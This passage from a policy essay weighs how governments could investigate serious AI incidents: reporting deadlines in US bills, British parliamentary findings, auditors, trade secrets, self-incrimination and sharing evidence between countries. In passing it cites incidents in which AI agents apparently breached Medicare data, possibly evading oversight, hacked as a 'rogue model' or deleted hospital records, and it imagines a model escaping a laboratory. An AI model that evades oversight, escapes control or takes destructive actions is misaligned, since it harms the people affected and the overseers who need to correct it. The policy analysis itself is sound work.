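Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsors the AI Incident Reporting Act, which PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) covered in June. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, developers would have seven days to report an incident, and would have to describe the safeguards that failed and how they had responded. The commerce secretary could then investigate, issue subpoenas and impose penalties of up to $2 million per violation per day. These powers are closer to an inquiry's than those in the FRONTIER Act, but the information that companies submitted would be exempt from public disclosure.

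The Medicare breach, which OpenAI had documented by 12 August but did not disclose until 10 September, shows how much depends on these details.

| Law or bill | Deadline to report | Would it have covered the Medicare breach? | Could officials then compel more evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Without undue delay | Probably not, since OpenAI had not released the model | Yes, including access to the model |
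| California's SB 53, in force | 15 days | Probably not, since nobody was hurt | Not under this law |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed | Seven days | Possibly, if the agent's actions counted as evading oversight | Yes, by subpoena |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | 72 hours | Probably, as a loss of control | No |

If the FRONTIER Act had been law, the US Commerce Department would probably have learned of the breach by 15 August. Australia would still have had to wait for the department or OpenAI to tell it. No deadline in the table would have required a report before August, because each one starts when the company discovers the incident or determines that it has happened. To get earlier warning, lawmakers would also have to require companies to monitor their agents. Otherwise, companies could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

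Moran also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act with the Democrat Ted Lieu. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or limit dangerous models, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Companies would have to report incidents and could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation.

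Officials with the power to shut down a model could prevent further harm, but a badly planned shutdown could make an investigation harder. OpenAI's shutdown of the main model in the Hugging Face attack left outside researchers unable to test it. Perez found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven of the forty instruments, and none fully specified what people must preserve when they stop one. Any shutdown law could easily fix this by requiring the company to keep the weights, logs and settings until investigators have copied them.

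Senator Mark Warner's bill, which would also create the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, takes a gentler approach by letting companies, public bodies and researchers voluntarily report incidents to the government's standards institute. The bill defines a safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering people, property or the environment. This is broad enough to include near misses, but a company could keep an embarrassing one to itself.

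None of these bills was close to becoming law in the autumn. House committees had approved eleven AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached a vote of the full House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reported that senators from both parties were negotiating a separate safety bill. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety. Its plans include gathering developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers after a security incident, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). The caucus could hold such a briefing within days, but it cannot make anyone attend.

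### Britain's missing powers

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Britain has no law that guarantees officials access to models, requires companies to report incidents or lets the government halt a deployment. The MPs also wanted independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on how companies use models internally before release, and better protection for whistleblowers.

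MPs gathered some of their evidence quickly. On 13 October they heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) recounts. The committee published its report 36 days later, but it was assessing the law, which is much easier than reconstructing an accident.

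Its ten headings do not include a body to investigate accidents, but filling some of the gaps would help any investigator. If a law gave the AI Security Institute access to models before release, officials would already have tested the hospital agent when it failed. With mandatory reporting, ministers would learn that there was something to investigate. The committee praised the institute but noted that it is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models or news of incidents.

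Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had reached similar conclusions in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the law "patchy and confused" and said that no single body coordinated AI regulation. The committee wanted a new oversight body with authority over the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. That authority would matter after an accident because the supply chain includes both the developer and the customer. An investigator with power over only the customer, such as a hospital, might never see the developer's test results.

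The government has moved cautiously away from its earlier position. In January, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to parliament, that AI should be regulated "at the point of use" under the laws for each sector. By September, Narayan (2026) was telling the business committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham (2026) sent *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* to the MPs who chair parliament's committees. But a letter cannot give an investigator legal powers, so the chair of an inquiry set up now would still have to rely on the *Inquiries Act 2005*.

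### Whether existing laws are enough

Google told the Australian parliamentary committee that existing sector laws were sufficient, much as the British government had argued in January. Such laws have advantages. A health regulator, for example, knows what safe hospital software looks like, already has inspectors and can act without waiting for parliament to create a new body. The government may also have more influence as a customer than as an investigator. Narayan noted that the Procurement Act 2023 can keep risky AI suppliers out of public contracts, and a developer that wanted to sell to the health service would have a strong reason to explain an accident.

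But a sector regulator usually sees the organisation that used the model, not the one that developed it. The human rights committee found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to their customers, who are often less able to spot or prevent a danger. Suppose the same model deleted records in a hospital, a bank and a port. Three regulators might each conclude that a customer had set it up badly, although the three cases together would suggest that the developer was responsible. If an unreleased model escaped from a laboratory, it might not fall under any sector's rules.

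Sector regulators could share their findings and choose one of them to lead. This would be a sensible first step and quicker than legislating, but someone would still need both the power to demand the developer's records and the staff to understand them.

### An investigator, a regulator or a one-off inquiry

A regulator with investigative powers could deal with an AI company before, during and after a failure. It would know how the company stored its records and could threaten to restrict the company's products if the company hid them. The European Commission has this advantage over a British inquiry. A permanent regulator could also use what it learned from one incident to change the rules for every developer, whereas an inquiry can only make recommendations.

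However, the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to the incident. If it had approved the hospital agent's safety plan, it would have a reason to blame the hospital. Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the US Department of Transportation in 1975, partly so that crash investigators could criticise the officials who regulate transport. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed why that independence can matter, because American regulators had certified the aircraft.

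This is the main reason to want a standing investigator instead. It would have its own experts, could start work on the day of an accident and would have no past approvals of its own to defend. In Congress, the nearest equivalent is Senator Ed Markey's proposed Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, which would have permanent staff and the power to subpoena witnesses. In Britain, Andrew Williams's proposed Council of Inquiries would mainly advise on when to hold an inquiry, so it would not supply the technicians.

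A permanent AI investigator would have plenty of smaller cases to practise on, even if disasters were rare. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour by late September. Recruiting experts would be harder, and so might keeping them between disasters, because people who understand frontier models can earn far more at the companies they would be investigating. They may also hope to work there later.

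The same concern has already arisen about the leaders of public bodies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked ministers how they had assessed conflicts of interest before letting Matt Clifford remain chair of ARIA, a government research funder, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. She also asked whether some conflicts would be too serious to manage through recusal. Any AI investigator would need to decide which conflicts are that serious before its first case.

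A permanent body also needs protection from the government. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials. A president who disliked an investigation might therefore be able to dismiss the members of the board proposed in Markey's bill, although the board would still exist in law.

A one-off inquiry is slower, but it can examine the regulator and the standing investigator as well as the company. It can also be led by a judge who has never worked in AI and so has no past or future clients to protect. These advantages matter most when people suspect a cover-up or when ministers ignored a warning.

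A government could combine a standing investigator with a later inquiry, but it would also need a regulator able to act on the investigator's findings. If a government creates only a regulator, that regulator will eventually have to judge its own work.

### Evaluators who need permission

Some companies and researchers would rather place outside evaluators inside AI companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic began to do in late 2026. These evaluators can see a problem before it becomes an accident. The arrangement also needs no new law and does not require the government to recruit scarce experts.

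A coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. It accepted that these arrangements were progress but objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). It wanted independent audits of AI models to be mandatory. An evaluator with a legal right of access could keep asking about a failed test even if the company no longer wanted to answer.

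Mandatory audits would not necessarily be independent, because a company may still choose and pay its auditor. The FRONTIER Act would address this by licensing the verification organisations and having Congress's audit agency report each year on whether they remained independent. According to PolicyRisk (2026), the Act would also protect these organisations from most lawsuits over the harms they assess, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protection might encourage auditors to take the work, but it would also give them less reason to be careful.

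Perez proposes giving independent evaluators and supervising authorities an enforceable right to the evidence needed to decide whether to stop a system. This would help an inquiry even if the inquiry had no such right, because it could start with records that someone outside the company had already obtained.

### Trade secrets and state secrets

Developers can reasonably object that an investigator might expose their most valuable secrets. A competitor or hostile government could run a model if it had the stolen weights, and detailed records of a hacking agent's methods could help criminals. These risks are good reasons to control who sees the material, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from an investigator altogether, because several laws and bills already separate disclosure to officials from disclosure to the public.

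The FRONTIER Act would let developers keep sensitive material confidential while giving the regulator an unredacted copy. Warner's board could close a session to protect proprietary information or security vulnerabilities. An investigator could also avoid holding the weights by running its tests on the company's computers or in a secure government laboratory with no internet connection.

Deciding what the public should see afterwards is harder. If the hospital agent failed because of a secret training method, an honest report would have to say something about that method. The investigator could describe the type of training and publish the test that exposed the fault, without giving enough detail for a competitor to copy the method. The company should be able to suggest cuts, but if it also made the final decision, readers would not know whether it had removed something because it was secret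 or because it was embarrassing.

Governments can use national security to withhold their own findings as well as a company's secrets. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, the government cited a way of bypassing the models' safeguards but published no specific security finding, and Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages by 1 July. The order showed that officials could act against a frontier developer within days of a model's release, but outsiders had no official findings to help them judge whether the government or Anthropic was right.

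Some proposals would give security agencies the main role in responding to AI incidents. In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems*, Alejandro Ortega (2025) suggested that developers should write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system and notify a government agency when something went wrong. The agency would then help to change the company's safety procedures. A security agency could share intelligence about an attacker that an ordinary regulator would not see, but it would also be inclined to keep its conclusions secret.

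In Britain, a statutory inquiry can hear secret intelligence in private, but an inquest cannot. The government therefore replaced the inquest into Alexander Litvinenko's poisoning in London with a statutory inquiry. Its chair heard some evidence in private and still published a report in 2016, which concluded that President Putin had probably approved the killing. An AI inquiry could handle secret evidence about a cyberattack in the same way. But ministers can restrict what an inquiry publishes, so they would have to be willing to let it name an ally, or a company they rely on, if the evidence implicated one.

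### Self-incrimination and honest reporting

A duty to report an incident may force a company to supply evidence for its own prosecution, and protection against this varies by country. American companies cannot claim the constitutional right against self-incrimination, although their employees can. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, that the Commission could make a company hand over documents and answer factual questions but could not make it admit to breaking the law. A similar rule for AI would let investigators ask what an agent did and when staff noticed, while leaving the company free to dispute whether it was negligent.

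Under Moran's incident-reporting bill, material that a developer created only to prepare its report could not be used against it in civil, criminal or administrative cases. On a natural reading, prosecutors could still use the original logs and emails, because those existed before the report. A company would therefore risk little by analysing its mistake honestly, but it could not protect an old email by attaching it to a report.

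Companies could still respond to strict duties by writing less down. If any message raising a concern might be subpoenaed, a manager might tell engineers to discuss test results by phone. Companies might also be less willing to report problems voluntarily, as OpenAI eventually did in Australia, if the first to admit a problem became the first to face an investigation. Lawmakers should take this objection seriously, since outsiders learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told them.

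Aviation has reduced the problem by giving pilots a reason to report. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI law could likewise reduce the fine for a near miss that a company reported within three days, and increase it for one that the company concealed. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot usually decides alone whether to report, whereas an engineer who notices a problem at an AI company may have to persuade the legal department.

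That engineer therefore needs a way to report directly. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public, including employees, report confidentially. But the bill left out the whistleblower protections in the longer draft it came from, so it would not stop the company from dismissing the employee afterwards. SB 53 does protect some whistleblowers in California. A well-placed employee may be more useful to an investigator than a formal report, because the employee can say which records to ask for.

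### Passing evidence between countries

The national laws described here could leave a country with plenty of evidence that it cannot share. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the list does not mention foreign investigators. The EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have a suitable confidentiality agreement. Neither a British public inquiry nor the AI Security Institute is a regulator. If Britain created an AI regulator, it would be the obvious body to receive the Commission's evidence and could perhaps pass some of it to an inquiry.

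The FTC has a more useful power under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, which lets it gather evidence in the United States for foreign agencies investigating deceptive or similar commercial practices. Britain's consumer regulator might therefore be able to get a San Francisco developer's safety tests if the company had misled British customers about them. An inquiry would have a weaker claim to the FTC's help because it does not enforce consumer law. The Act will expire in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

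The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. It therefore asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety. Such a convention would help investigators most by requiring countries to notify others affected, preserve evidence and carry out one another's requests for it. These duties are less ambitious than a worldwide limit on AI development, so governments that disagree about regulation might still accept them.

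Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. A UN body could give countries a common definition of an incident and a place to send warnings. Its experts could offer a third opinion when governments disagree about the cause of a failure. Small countries without their own AI experts would probably benefit most.

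A UN body could not inspect a private company's records unless the company agreed or its government required it to hand them over. The UN Security Council can impose duties on countries, but the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, can each veto its decisions. In 2015 the Council created an investigative team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

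The following year, members of the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban voted to give its staff a similar job, and no country could veto the decision. Governments could write the same voting rule into an AI convention. The convention would bind only the countries that joined, so it would do little to help an inquiry get evidence from OpenAI or Anthropic if the United States stayed out. Even a member might refuse to cooperate, as Syria did with the new investigators despite belonging to the chemical weapons treaty.
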